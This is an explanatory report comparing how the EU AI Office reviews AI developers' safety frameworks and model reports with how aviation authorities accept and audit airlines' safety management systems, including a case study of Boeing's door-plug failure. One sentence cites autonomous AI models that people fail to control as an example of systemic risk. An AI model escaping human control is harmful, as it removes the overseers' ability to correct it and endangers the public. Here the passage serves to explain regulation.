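# How the EU AI Office reviews AI developers' safety frameworks, compared with how aviation authorities accept and monitor airlines' safety management systems

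## What are an airline's safety management system and an AI developer's safety framework?

An airline or other aviation organisation uses a safety management system (SMS) to find hazards, control risks, check its own performance and assign responsibility for safety. National aviation authorities require airlines to have one and check that it works. The nearest equivalent for developers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is the safety framework, a document describing how a developer tests its models for dangerous abilities, how much risk it will accept, and what precautions it takes as the models grow more capable. In the European Union, developers that have signed a code of practice send their frameworks to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models.

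Authorities cannot check every flight or every chatbot answer, so in both fields the law requires companies to manage their own risks and an authority to oversee how they do so. Aviation has used this approach for longer. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency with 193 member states, gathered its safety management rules into a single volume in 2013, while the EU duties on AI developers began to apply in August 2025.

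### The airline's system

The international rules are in ICAO's *Annex 19 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2016), which supplements the 1944 treaty governing international air travel. Under it, every state must require an SMS from the airlines under its authority that fly internationally for commercial purposes, as well as from repair organisations, aircraft manufacturers, air traffic services and certified airports. ICAO's *Adoption of Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2025) revises the text from 26 November 2026 and adds heliports and operators of remotely piloted aircraft, but an SMS will still have four components, divided into twelve elements. An invented airline that wants to start flying to an airport in a narrow mountain valley can illustrate this structure.

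Under *safety policy and objectives* (the amendment adds "resources" to the name), the airline sets out who is accountable for safety. It names an accountable executive, who cannot delegate that accountability. It also appoints a safety manager, writes an SMS manual and decides which managers may accept which risks. At the invented airline, the chief executive signs a policy that protects pilots who report their own honest mistakes, and only the director of flight operations may approve a route with a high risk rating. ICAO's online guidance includes a real example from the airline Flybe, whose accountable manager and chief executive both signed the policy. Flybe also made a poster of the main principles for staff who might never read the full text.

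*Safety risk management* means finding hazards and controlling the risks they create. ICAO defines a risk as the predicted probability and severity of a hazard's consequences. Pilots flying into the valley face sudden winds and high ground close to the flight path. The airline judges a collision with the mountainside to be very unlikely but catastrophic, so it assigns the route only to captains who have practised the approach in a simulator and sets a wind speed above which they must divert.

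*Safety assurance* is how the airline finds out whether these precautions work. It might use flight recordings to count how many approaches into the valley were too fast or too steep, compare the number with a target, and audit whether crews actually divert. Safety assurance also covers changes, so if the airline later wants to use a larger aircraft on the route, it has to identify and manage the new risks.

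*Safety promotion* consists of training and communication. The airline trains the crews and tells them why the wind limit exists, since ICAO requires airlines to explain the reasons for new safety procedures.

Annex 19 binds states, and each state has to impose the SMS requirement on its airlines through its own law. The United States does this in Part 5 of its federal aviation regulations. The annex also obliges a state to make sure an organisation meets the requirements before it may use its certificate, and to keep checking this through inspections and audits. An SMS is one of those requirements, so an airline needs one to get its operating certificate and must maintain it to keep the certificate. The airline's home state must also find the SMS acceptable. However, a state that does not comply with an ICAO standard can notify ICAO of the difference, so the force of the requirement ultimately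 depends on national law.

### Which AI models the EU rules cover

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and be built into many kinds of product. The large language models behind chatbots are an example. According to the law firm DLA Piper's summary of the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a model will usually count as general-purpose if its training took at least 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP) and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A floating-point operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as one multiplication, and the total measures how much computing went into the training.

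A much smaller group of models carries what the Act calls systemic risk. The European Commission's Q&A *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* describes this as the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time, or from other models with an equivalent impact. Its examples are models that make chemical or biological weapons easier to develop, and autonomous models that people fail to control.

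The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a hundred times the figure in the rule of thumb for general-purpose models. The Commission, relying on a 2024 estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI, put the cost of such a training run at tens of millions of euros. The Commission can raise or supplement the threshold as the technology advances, and it can designate a model below the threshold based on criteria such as the results of capability tests, the number of users or the model's access to tools.

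Computing power is a rough proxy for danger, but a developer knows early how much it will use. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or of learning that it will reach it, which can happen well before training ends. A provider (the Act's word for the company that develops a model and places it on the EU market) may contest the presumption, though the burden of proof is heavy. According to DLA Piper, it must show from the model's capabilities that no systemic risk exists, and showing that it has controlled the risk is not enough.

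Article 55 of the Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate their models and to assess and mitigate systemic risks, including those that arise during development. Providers must also track, document and report serious incidents, and maintain adequate cybersecurity for the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on. These duties also apply to providers that release their models openly for anyone to download.

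### The Code's ten commitments

The four duties leave a great deal open, such as how much testing is enough and who in the company should decide that a risk is acceptable. The Code of Practice of July 2025, which independent experts drafted after wide consultation, supplies the detail. Its third chapter, on safety and security, concerns only the European Commission's "small number of providers of the most advanced models". There Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out ten commitments. A company that signs the chapter undertakes to:

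1. adopt a state-of-the-art Safety and Security Framework, apply it and keep it up to date;
2. identify the systemic risks that stem from its model;
3. analyse each of those risks, with model evaluations among other methods;
4. decide whether the risks are acceptable, and proceed only if they are;
5. put safety mitigations in place, such as filters or restricted access;
6. secure the model against theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release;
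7. report to the AI Office on each model in a Safety and Security Model Report;
8. assign responsibility for systemic risk within the company, with the resources to match;
9. track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office;
10. keep further records, and publish summaries of its Framework and Model Reports where assessing or reducing the risks requires it.

### What a Framework and a Model Report contain

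The Framework covers the whole company. In it, a signatory describes its current and planned processes for assessing and reducing systemic risk, and explains how it allocates responsibility and updates the document. The Framework centres on the criteria the company uses to decide whether a risk is acceptable. The company normally defines tiers for these criteria, which are measurable levels of capability. For instance, a developer might set one tier at the point where a model gives real help to a novice trying to make a known toxin, and a higher tier where it helps an expert make a new one. At least one tier must be beyond what the present model has reached. The company states which precautions it would need for each tier, and estimates when it will build a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far.

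The company chooses these tiers itself. Samwald and colleagues require it to justify them and to leave a safety margin for ways the assessment could go wrong, such as tests that miss some of a model's capabilities or users who get around the safeguards. They accept risk estimates in words, such as "moderate" or "critical", and do not require numbers.

The Model Report shows how the company applied all this to one model. It holds a description of the model, its training and its expected use, together with the instructions that the company gives the model about how to behave. The heart of it is a detailed justification for judging the risks acceptable, with the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The company must also supply:

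- all results of evaluations that bear on the systemic risks, with an account of how it ran and scored them;
- at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that others can interpret the results for themselves;
- its safety and security mitigations, with the limits of the safety measures;
- any available reports from independent external evaluators, or a justification if it used none;
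- an outline of how it means to develop the model over the next six months.

Much of this resembles an airline's SMS. The eighth commitment allocates responsibility much as the policy component of an SMS does, including through its rule that an executive who monitors risk must not also run research or product development. Identifying, analysing and mitigating risks corresponds to safety risk management. Monitoring after release corresponds to assurance, as does the review of the Framework at least every twelve months, in which the company has to record any failures to follow it. Signatories also undertake to foster a "healthy risk culture", which corresponds to promotion.

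An SMS and a Framework differ in how much regulation they build on. ICAO treats compliance with existing safety regulations as the foundation of an airline's SMS, and those regulations set out a good deal about how to run a safe operation before the airline writes its own manual. An AI developer has far less to build on. The Code's drafters acknowledge that the best methods for making these models safe are still an open problem, and they often ask only for measures that are "appropriate" or "state of the art". A Framework therefore depends more on the company's own judgement than an SMS does.

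### When the duties apply, and what they bind

The Article 55 duties have applied since 2 August 2025 to models that reached the market on or after that date. The Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026. According to the law firm WSGR, it can now demand information, obtain access to models for evaluation, require corrective measures and impose fines. Providers of models that were already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, but this extension does not cover models that were still awaiting release in August 2025. The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments that postponed the Act's main requirements for high-risk AI systems, did not change these dates.

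Under the Code, a signatory releasing a new model must have its Framework approved internally within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release. It must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approval, so the AI Office may see a signatory's first Framework only about a week before release. The Model Report is due by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith, the full report may follow up to 15 business days later, provided that the signatory sends an interim version without delay. For its most capable models, a signatory updates the report at least every six months, unless, for example, the model has not changed.

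These deadlines reflect a basic legal difference. An airline needs an SMS to meet the terms of its certificate, and it may not carry passengers without that certificate. An AI developer needs no licence and can release a model without waiting for anyone's consent, though it notifies the Commission and has to fulfil its duties.

The Code is voluntary, but the duties behind it apply whether or not a company signs. A company that does not sign must show in some other way that its measures are adequate, effective and proportionate. When the Code was published, the European Commission said that signing would bring a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty. The Commission may also count a company's commitments in its favour when it sets a fine. However, Samwald and colleagues state that adherence to the Code is not conclusive evidence that a company has met its obligations. A developer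 could depart from the Code and comply with the Act by other means, and the Commission could find that a developer following the Code had breached the Act.

Airlines and AI developers each write the document that is supposed to restrain them. An airline's crews can ignore the procedures in its manual, and a developer can rush the careful tests it describes. The authority's part begins once the system exists, and this report compares what each authority does with it.

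## How does an aviation authority accept and monitor a safety management system?

An aviation authority examines an airline's SMS before granting an operating certificate, and it keeps auditing the airline for as long as it flies. The European Union and the United States both do this, but they differ in how formally the authority judges the SMS itself. Some operators can start flying without any decision from the authority.

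### Acceptance, approval and declaration

*Acceptance* is the authority's finding that an organisation's system meets the rules. The authority may record it separately or express it by issuing the certificate.

*Approval* is a formal decision on a particular document, procedure or change. The organisation has to obtain it before going ahead.

A *declaration* is the organisation's own statement that it complies with the rules. The authority keeps the declaration on file and can check it later, but the organisation can begin without the authority's agreement.

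EU law lets some operators, such as a company that flies its own business jet or a firm that surveys land from the air, start flying on the basis of a declaration. The operator sends this form to its national authority before it begins, lists any alternative methods it uses to meet the rules, and sends an amended form when something changes. According to guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which drafts the common rules, the operator uses the form to acknowledge its responsibilities and to inform the authority that it exists, so that the authority can oversee it.

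An airline that sells seats to the public cannot use this route and needs a certificate. The Polish Civil Aviation Authority's *Certification and Oversight* (2014) also includes an intermediate option, an authorisation for high-risk specialised flights. So in European aviation, the prior check becomes stricter as the danger to other people grows.

### How an airline gets its certificate in the EU

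The rules for airlines are in the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 965/2012* (2012). Rules in the annex that binds operators have codes beginning with ORO, and those in the annex that binds authorities have codes beginning with ARO. EASA adds "acceptable means of compliance" (AMC), which are non-binding methods for meeting a rule, and "guidance material" (GM), and labels each text with the code of the rule it explains. The United Kingdom kept this system when it left the EU, so the British Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) publishes its own copies of many of the same texts.

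Rule ORO.GEN.200, reproduced in the UK CAA's *ORO.GEN.200 Management system*, sets out the management system an airline must build. Its requirements largely match the four components of an SMS, although its term for the accountable executive is "accountable manager".

The EU requires a "management system" rather than an SMS because the rule also covers compliance monitoring, in which the airline audits itself against the regulations and its own manuals. According to EASA's *GM3 ORO.GEN.200(a)(3) Management system* and the texts published with it, the manager in charge of compliance monitoring should have direct access to the accountable manager and to every part of the airline, and auditors should not be responsible for the work they audit.

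When the airline applies for a certificate, the national authority must verify that it meets all these requirements. The UK CAA's *AMC1 ARO.GEN.310(a) Initial certification procedure* describes the usual steps. The authority assesses the management system and reviews the operations manual and other documents, then audits the airline at its premises. It should also either require one or more demonstration flights, operated as if passengers were on board, or send an inspector on a flight at the earliest opportunity.

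At this point the authority can judge how well the airline has designed its system, but it has little evidence of how the system performs, because a new airline has no record of finding and dealing with hazards in daily operations. That evidence accumulates only after the airline is certified, so the authority needs to keep checking.

### The audit cycle

The authority plans its later checks in cycles of no more than 24 months. Each cycle must include meetings with the accountable manager, as well as audits and inspections, some of them unannounced where appropriate. In an audit, the authority systematically collects and evaluates evidence, such as a year of training records, to see how far the airline meets the requirements. An inspection relies more on observation and judgement, for example watching a crew prepare for departure, and sometimes includes measurements or tests.

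If the airline's safety performance declines, the authority may shorten the cycle. It may extend it to 36 months if, over the previous 24 months, the airline has:

- identified hazards and managed the associated risks effectively;
- shown that it has full control over all changes;
- received no level 1 findings, which are the more serious kind;
- completed every corrective action on time.

For an extension to 48 months, the airline must also have an effective system for continuously reporting its safety performance and compliance to the authority, which must have approved that system. EASA's *Draft Annex to draft Commission Implementing Regulation* would broaden the first of the four conditions, requiring the airline to show that its whole management system is effective, including the part that monitors compliance.

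The cycle is the maximum time the authority has to cover the airline, and the authority decides how much to do within it. EASA explains in its published answers on the *Part ARO* rules that the authority should carry out at least one on-site audit in each cycle. The number of additional audits is not fixed and depends on past results and on how much confidence the authority has in the operator. An airline with a 48-month cycle could therefore go a long time between on-site audits, during which the authority would rely heavily on the airline's reports.

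Under the UK CAA's *AMC1 ARO.GEN.305(c) Oversight programme*, the authority should also take the airline's hazard identification and risk assessments into account when it plans audits. This directs inspectors to the areas the airline considers most dangerous, but if the airline has overlooked a hazard, its risk assessments will give inspectors no reason to look for it. The authority must use the results of earlier audits and inspections too, which provides a partial safeguard.

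### EASA's four grades

Authorities can use EASA's *Management System Assessment Tool* (2017) to judge how well an airline manages safety, which is harder than confirming that it has a safety manual. The tool divides a management system into features, such as the safety policy or the handling of reports from staff, and the inspector gives each feature one of four grades. The table explains each grade, based on the tool and later descriptions of it. The examples come from a form that EASA uses to assess the safety policies of companies that design aircraft.

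| Grade | What the inspector needs to find | Example for a safety policy |
|---|---|---|
| Present | The organisation's documents include the feature | The accountable manager has signed a policy that includes a commitment to continuous improvement |
| Suitable | The feature fits the organisation's size, nature and complexity, and the risk in its activity | The policy is easy to read and the company has written it for its own circumstances |
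| Operating | The organisation uses the feature, and it produces results | The company reviews the policy periodically |
| Effective | The feature achieves its purpose and improves safety | The accountable manager understands the policy clearly and is fully engaged in carrying it out |

The assessor lists the evidence on the form, adds notes and ticks a grade. The *SMS Evaluation Tool* (2019) from SM ICG, an international group of aviation authorities, uses the same four grades, so inspectors outside the EU can work with them too.

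EASA describes what the inspector should expect to see for each feature at three of the grades, but not for "suitable", because what suits one organisation may not suit another. The organisation has to justify its choice, and the authority assesses the justification. The AI Code of Practice leaves a similar gap when it asks for "appropriate" measures. Aviation inspectors still have to use judgement, but they can compare one airline's answer with those of many others.

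The tool is not legally binding, and EASA warns inspectors against treating it as a checklist. The agency notes that an organisation can comply with the rules without being safe, and it wants authorities to train their inspectors to recognise the difference. EASA also expects authorities to take the grades into account when they set the length of an airline's audit cycle.

### The United States: from acceptance to declaration

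The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) made SMS a requirement for large airlines in 2015, through Part 5 of the federal aviation regulations. Each airline had to submit a plan for introducing its SMS, and the FAA had to find the finished system acceptable.

The FAA's *Safety Management Systems* (2024) extended the SMS requirement to charter operators, air tour companies, and certain aircraft manufacturers. According to the FAA's *Significant Part 5 Changes*, the 2024 rule also required airlines that already had an acceptable SMS to revise it, but neither the SMS nor the revisions now need FAA acceptance. The airline must still give the FAA, on request, the information that shows its SMS meets the rules.

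The table shows the deadlines for each kind of organisation as of August 2026, from eCFR's *Safety Management Systems*, the US government's online edition of the regulation.

| Organisation | What it must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Large airlines that already had an acceptable SMS | Revise the SMS to meet the 2024 rule | 28 May 2025 |
| Existing charter and air tour operators | Introduce an SMS and submit a declaration of compliance | 28 May 2027 |
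| Existing manufacturers within the rule | Submit an implementation plan for FAA approval | 28 November 2024 |
| The same manufacturers | Put the SMS into operation | 28 May 2027 |

New airlines, charter companies and air tour operators must have an SMS before they start operating. If a new operator needs a certificate, the FAA evaluates both the design and the performance of its SMS during certification. A manufacturer applying for a production certificate must submit its SMS plan for approval during certification, and then has up to 36 months to put the SMS into operation.

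A charter or air tour operator may scale its SMS to its size. For example, a pilot who runs a charter business alone does not need a confidential system for employees to report hazards. But the operator must have the SMS working before it declares compliance. A model declaration in Vertical Aviation International's *SMS Workshop Station 8 CAA Engage* (2026) opens by stating that the organisation has prepared it to demonstrate compliance with Part 5.

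The FAA does not have to approve or reject the declaration. In its guidance to inspectors, the FAA (2026) tells the responsible office to update the operator's entry in its oversight database and check the SMS later, during routine oversight. Inspectors have a set of questions for each of the four components of an SMS, according to an earlier edition of the guidance (FAA, 2025). A badly designed SMS could therefore operate for some time before an inspector examined it.

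AI developers that sign the Code of Practice send in their documents but need no decision on them before releasing a model, so the process is much closer to declaration than to acceptance. However, they submit far more than a charter operator, which keeps its evidence until the FAA asks for it.

However, an existing charter operator that declares its SMS already has a certificate, so the FAA has examined its business. An AI developer has passed no comparable examination. It is more like the European company with a business jet, which informs the authority and starts flying. European aviation uses that procedure where fewer members of the public are at risk, but the AI Act applies a similar one to the models it treats as the most dangerous.

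### An example: unstable landing approaches

Suppose the invented airline that flies into a mountain valley discovers a problem with its landings there. Pilots call an approach stable when, by a set height above the runway, often 1,000 feet, the aircraft is on the correct path at the correct speed, with its wheels and flaps in position for landing. If the approach is unstable at that point, the crew should "go around", which means climbing away and trying again. A crew that continues may touch down too far along the runway to stop in time.

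An airline's aircraft record their speed, height and many other measurements throughout each flight. In flight data monitoring, as described in EASA's *Explanatory Note to ED Decision 2025/020/R* (2025), the airline routinely collects these recordings and uses software to search them for abnormal values or departures from procedure. It uses the results to find hazards and check its precautions, but not to punish crews. EU rules require such a programme for commercial aeroplanes with a maximum take-off mass above 27 tonnes. EASA lists the management of the approach path among its safety issues for airlines.

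Over three months, the software flags 53 of the airline's 700 approaches to the valley as unstable. Analysts examine each recording and reject 11 because of a faulty sensor, which leaves 42, or 6%. At the airline's other airports, 1% of approaches are unstable. Crews went around on only 3 of the 42, although the airline's procedures require a go-around from every unstable approach.

The recordings show what the aircraft did but do not fully explain why. Several pilots have reported that air traffic controllers keep them high until they have crossed a ridge, which leaves little time to descend and slow down. A tailwind makes this worse. The reports match the recordings, since 30 of the 42 approaches involved a late descent.

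**Assessing the risk.** The safety manager opens an entry in the airline's risk register. EASA's sample register has columns for the following items, and the airline might complete them like this:

| Item | The airline's entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Late descent over the ridge, often with a tailwind |
| Incident sequence | The aircraft arrives high and fast, lands too far along the runway and runs off the end |
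| Existing controls | Crews must go around from an unstable approach |
| Risk before further action | Severity hazardous, likelihood occasional: unacceptable |
| Additional mitigation | Earlier descent by agreement with air traffic control; a lower tailwind limit; a simulator exercise for every captain on the route |
| Risk after further action | Severity hazardous, likelihood remote: acceptable with monitoring |
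| Actions and owners | Director of flight operations to contact air traffic control and change the limit; head of training to run the exercise |
| Monitoring | Monthly rate of unstable approaches, with a target below 2% |

The severity stays the same because the measures make running off the end of the runway less likely, but no less dangerous. Part 5 would require a US airline in this position to judge, before introducing the measures, whether they would reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The airline would also have to tell others who could help address the hazard, in this case including the air traffic controllers.

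**Checking the result.** Six months later, the rate has fallen to 2.5% (18 unstable approaches out of 720 in the latest quarter), and crews went around on 11 of the 18. This is a clear improvement but misses the target. The airline reopens the entry and finds that controllers still deny the earlier descent at busy times.

**What the auditor asks for.** An auditor from the national authority chooses this entry during a scheduled audit and follows it from start to finish. The auditor asks for:

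- the procedure that explains how the airline uses flight data in its risk assessments;
- the list of 53 flagged approaches, with the reasons for rejecting 11 of them;
- the original recordings of a few rejected approaches, so that an analyst can show why the airline discarded them;
- the name of the manager who accepted the remaining risk, and proof that this manager had the authority to do so;
- the training records of captains who have recently flown the route;
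- the messages to air traffic control and the monthly figures since the change.

The auditor also talks to pilots. If they do not know about the new tailwind limit, the signed papers count for much less.

The auditor judges the process present because the procedure is in the manual, and suitable because the airline has adapted its checks to the valley and can explain its choice of target. The register entry, the training and the monthly figures show that the process is operating. Whether it is effective is less clear, because the approaches have become safer but the airline has not reached its own target. One auditor might grade the process "operating" until the figures improve, while another might consider it effective because the airline noticed the shortfall and acted on it without prompting. An auditor therefore has to explain the grade in the notes and list the evidence for it.

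The training records show that three captains have flown into the valley without doing the simulator exercise that the airline had made compulsory. The auditor records this as a finding, because EU rules require an airline to follow its own procedures as well as the regulations. The authority then gives the airline a deadline to correct the problem. If the airline misses it, it fails one of the conditions for a 36-month audit cycle.

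The auditor has less guidance for judging whether the flight data programme itself is good enough. EASA found that its existing guidance set no minimum performance for such programmes and no minimum list of risks for them to cover. New guidance will add both from 1 January 2028. For operators that fly helicopters to offshore sites, EASA's *AMC & GM to Part-SPA* (2025) will set a target for analysts to validate at least 80% of significant events within 15 days of detection, which an auditor can check.

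## Has this kind of oversight made aviation safer?

Authorities require airlines to have an SMS because they expect it to prevent accidents. Researchers have found this hard to confirm, since crashes are rare and airlines have made many other changes over the same period. Investigators have learned more from individual cases, especially Boeing's. The FAA accepted Boeing's SMS three years before a panel came off one of the company's new aircraft in flight.

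Canada's transport minister announced in June 2005 that airlines would have to introduce an SMS and name an accountable executive (Flight Safety Foundation, 2005). Australia's requirement for scheduled airlines followed in 2009 and the American one in 2015. Transport Canada's *Background* page on safety management systems explains the department's reasoning. The accident rate per departure had fallen since the Second World War, largely thanks to better technology, but had levelled off over the previous decade. If the rate stayed the same while traffic grew, there would be more accidents, which the department assumed the public would not accept.

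### Why accident counts are a poor test

Civil aviation accident rates have fallen, but comparing the rates before and after airlines adopted SMS cannot show how much of the fall SMS caused. *The Relationship Between the Improvement of the Safety Management System* starts from such a comparison. It dates ICAO's safety management manual to December 2010 and points to a dramatic fall in accident rates afterwards. But ICAO had already published a second edition of the manual in 2009, and countries introduced the SMS requirement in different years, so 2010 is not a clear dividing line between the periods before and after SMS. Airlines also kept buying newer aircraft and improving their training throughout the period.

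A second problem is that fatal accidents are rare, which makes it hard to tell whether SMS has reduced them. Suppose a country's airlines make a million flights a year and have one fatal accident for every two million flights. Over ten years, the country would expect five fatal accidents, or 3.5 if SMS reduced the risk by 30%.

The number of accidents would vary by chance, however. If accidents happen independently and at a steady rate, the probability of exactly *k* accidents when *m* are expected is *m*ᵏe⁻ᵐ/*k*! (the Poisson distribution). With no improvement, the country would still have a 27% chance of three or fewer accidents in the decade, which would look like success. With the full 30% improvement, it would have a 27% chance of five or more and could conclude that the oversight had failed. Even ten years of perfect records could therefore lead a country to the wrong conclusion.

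Researchers can count smaller incidents instead, which gives them far more data. However, an SMS encourages staff to report their mistakes, so reported incidents may rise as an airline becomes safer. Minor incidents may also have different causes from disasters.

### What the studies found

The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), which investigates accidents, published *A Systematic Review of the Effectiveness of Safety Management Systems* (Thomas, 2012). Thomas searched seven databases for research on the subject since 1980 and found 2,009 articles. Only 37 met his criteria, chiefly that a study had to measure a safety outcome in numbers. Of these, 23 concerned ordinary injuries at work and 14 rare, catastrophic accidents. Three of the 37 were about aviation.

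The studies were of low quality. Only one was a randomised controlled trial, in which chance decides who receives the intervention, and it did not measure safety outcomes. Seventeen others compared groups of organisations, such as companies with and without a certified SMS. Companies that choose to be certified may already be more careful, so such comparisons can make an SMS look more effective than it is. Another 16 relied on measurements taken at only one point in time, often from surveys.

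Many researchers also asked the same people to assess both the SMS and the safety record. A manager who is proud of the company may rate both highly, and the researcher will then find a link between them even if none exists.

Of the 19 studies that used objective measures, such as injury rates or observed staff behaviour, 15 were about injuries at work, and most of those showed benefits. Two of them, from manufacturing and the chemical industry, found significantly lower accident rates at companies with a certified SMS. But the researchers disagreed about which parts of the system mattered. Some pointed to accident investigation and audits, and others to tracking hazards or involving workers.

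Only four of the 19 concerned catastrophic accidents, and three of them bear directly on oversight:

- Hurst and colleagues (1996) applied a standard audit tool to the safety management of hazardous industrial sites in Europe. The scores did not predict injuries or leaks.
- Elliott and colleagues (2008) compared everyday safety with major accidents across several US industries and found no real relationship between the two.
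- Mearns and colleagues (2003) studied offshore oil and gas operators in the UK. They found fewer accidents where managers were committed to safety and where the company promoted and monitored its workers' health.

The first result is the most awkward for regulators, because they use audit scores to decide how closely to watch a company. It comes from one tool in another industry, so it does not show that EASA's four grades fail in the same way, but it does mean authorities should check whether airlines with better grades go on to have fewer serious incidents.

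Thomas concluded that organisations with a well-implemented SMS tend to be safer. In his summary, he goes further, writing that transport companies should expect "a positive return on safety" if they invest in one. The evidence he describes does not support so strong a claim, and he acknowledges that it cannot adequately show whether an SMS prevents catastrophic accidents.

Thomas also argues that some parts of an SMS can be justified without statistics, just as people accept parachutes without a randomised trial. For example, an airline has to find out what caused an accident to prevent it from happening again. This is a good reason to investigate accidents, but it does not establish that all twelve elements of an SMS are worth the effort. He suggests that adding more elements could even reduce safety if companies spread a limited budget too thinly.

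The question remains open in Australia. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Safety study into the limitations in the application of safety management systems* (2025), people widely credit these systems with improving aviation safety, but several recent investigations have found significant problems in how operators use them. The bureau is studying which problems are common.

### Boeing's voluntary system

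In December 2015, Boeing agreed to create an SMS as part of a settlement with the FAA over quality and certification problems that the agency had investigated in 13 cases. No regulation required manufacturers to have one at the time. The FAA accepted the system in December 2020. The inspector who advised Boeing on it later explained that the company had set up the necessary processes and procedures, that the FAA had watched Boeing carry them out, and that Boeing was working towards a mature programme.

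The FAA checked the system once after that, in June 2021. DOT OIG's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024), an audit by the US transportation department's inspector general, reports that FAA auditors found "zero unsatisfactory components or noncompliances" but suggested improvements, such as letting suppliers contribute information about risks.

On 5 January 2024, a panel separated from the left side of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 at about 14,800 feet as the aircraft climbed out of Portland, Oregon. The aircraft was about two months old. The panel, known as a door plug, closed off an exit that the airline did not use. The cabin lost pressure, and eight of the 177 people on board suffered minor injuries.

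The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US aviation accidents, found that four bolts holding the plug in place had been missing since the aircraft left the factory. According to the NTSB's *Boeing's Inadequate 'Training, Guidance and Oversight' Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025), workers at the factory in Renton, Washington, opened the plug on 18 September 2023 to reach rivets that needed repair. Somebody closed it the next day, when none of the specialists in that task were on duty. Boeing's rules required a "removal record" whenever staff disturbed a part that inspectors had already accepted. Nobody created one, so no quality inspector knew to check the plug.

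Boeing had known for years that its staff struggled with this rule. The instruction was more than 50 pages long and listed more situations where a record was unnecessary than where one was needed. The table, from the NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025), shows how often the problem had come up.

| Evidence about the removal instruction | Number | Period |
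|---|---|---|
| Substantive revisions by Boeing | 11 | 2013–2023 |
| Regulatory compliance issues that Boeing disclosed | 9 | 2018–2023 |
| Regulatory compliance issues that the FAA found | 7 | 2018–2023 |
| Quality alerts to staff | 12 | 2020–2023 |
| Reports from employees | 35 | January 2019 to April 2024 |

An SMS is meant to catch repeated problems like this, and Boeing's did so to some extent. In June 2023, three months before workers opened the plug, the company began a formal risk assessment of removals, partly because the data showed recurring problems. It was still working on the assessment when the accident happened.

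Boeing's SMS also lacked information about faults on the production line. The settlement had committed the company to using its SMS to learn from breaches of regulations, but Boeing handled these faults in a separate quality system that did not connect to the SMS. Boeing planned to integrate the two by 2025. When investigators interviewed 15 people who worked on the 737 production line, including managers and contractors, none could explain what an SMS was.

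### What the FAA's inspectors missed

The FAA did not neglect the factory. Between October 2022 and September 2023, its inspectors carried out 76 audits at Renton and recorded 68 suspected breaches, none of which specifically mentioned the removal instruction. Across Boeing's 737 and 787 factories and suppliers, DOT OIG counted more than 300 audits in three years, although the FAA's own rules required only 54. It gave several reasons why so many audits achieved so little:

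- Inspectors largely chose what to examine, based on their own experience and on what was happening that day. They mostly worked weekday day shifts, so they rarely saw tasks that Boeing did at other times.
- Final assembly of the two aircraft types involves more than 6,800 processes. The FAA recorded a process only if an inspector found a fault in it, so it could not tell which ones it had never checked.
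- Inspectors could not easily search the FAA's software for earlier breaches of the same kind. Repeated breaches should have led to tougher enforcement, but inspectors had to rely on memory to recognise them.
- Boeing had data showing which areas and shifts at its 787 factory had to redo the most work. FAA inspectors did not ask for it when they assessed the risks there.

The FAA also misread some of its own figures. In 2019, after two fatal crashes, it had taken over the final inspection of every new 737. In August 2023, FAA officials proposed handing part of this work back to Boeing, and one of them cited a steady improvement in quality. The inspector general's staff analysed that official's data and found that the average number of problems per aircraft had instead risen by 0.091 a month since December 2020, or nearly three more per aircraft by July 2023. Senior officials had not yet approved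 the proposal when the door plug came off.

None of the inspectors the NTSB interviewed had audited the SMS or been trained to oversee one. An FAA manager said the agency had no guidance on overseeing a system that the law did not require.

The investigators concluded that the probable cause was that Boeing did not give its factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight. They named the FAA's ineffective surveillance and audit planning as a contributing factor. They described Boeing's SMS as "an immature program" that lacked formal FAA oversight and had not identified the risk in advance.

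### The gap between the written system and the factory

In February 2024, an expert panel convened by the FAA under a 2020 law published a review of Boeing's safety management, which it had begun before the accident. The panel read more than 4,000 pages of company documents and conducted over 250 interviews at six locations. It found a "disconnect" between senior managers and other employees on safety culture, and interviewees doubted that they could report problems without retaliation. Some employees believed that the SMS should run alongside the existing safety systems without disturbing them. The panel focused on Boeing staff who carry out tasks on the FAA's behalf, but the same SMS covered the production lines.

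Similar evidence comes from a May 2024 survey obtained by staff of the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2024), in which only 47% of Boeing respondents agreed that schedule pressure did not lower their team's standards. The NTSB planned its own survey but cancelled it because a seven-week strike had disrupted production, so it reached no conclusion about whether Boeing's safety culture had contributed to the accident.

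The FAA intervened much more directly after the accident. It grounded 171 aircraft until airlines had inspected their door plugs, and it refused to let Boeing expand 737 production until the agency was satisfied that quality had improved. It also put more inspectors in the Renton factory and at a major supplier. According to the FAA's *Updates on Boeing 737-9 MAX Aircraft*, the agency finished a special audit of the production line, beyond its standard inspections, in March 2024. The Senate staff reported that the auditors recorded 23 examples of employees not following procedures or lacking proficiency.

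The FAA's administrator said in testimony published by the U.S. Department of Transportation that he had given Boeing 90 days to produce an improvement plan and received it on 30 May 2024. Boeing has since barred 737s from moving to the next position on the line until workers finish certain tasks, unless the company assesses the risk and plans how to manage it. The FAA accepted all 53 of the expert panel's recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing alone, according to the FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024). Reforming the FAA's own oversight will take longer, as its target dates for acting on the inspector general's report run to March 2028, more than four years after the accident.

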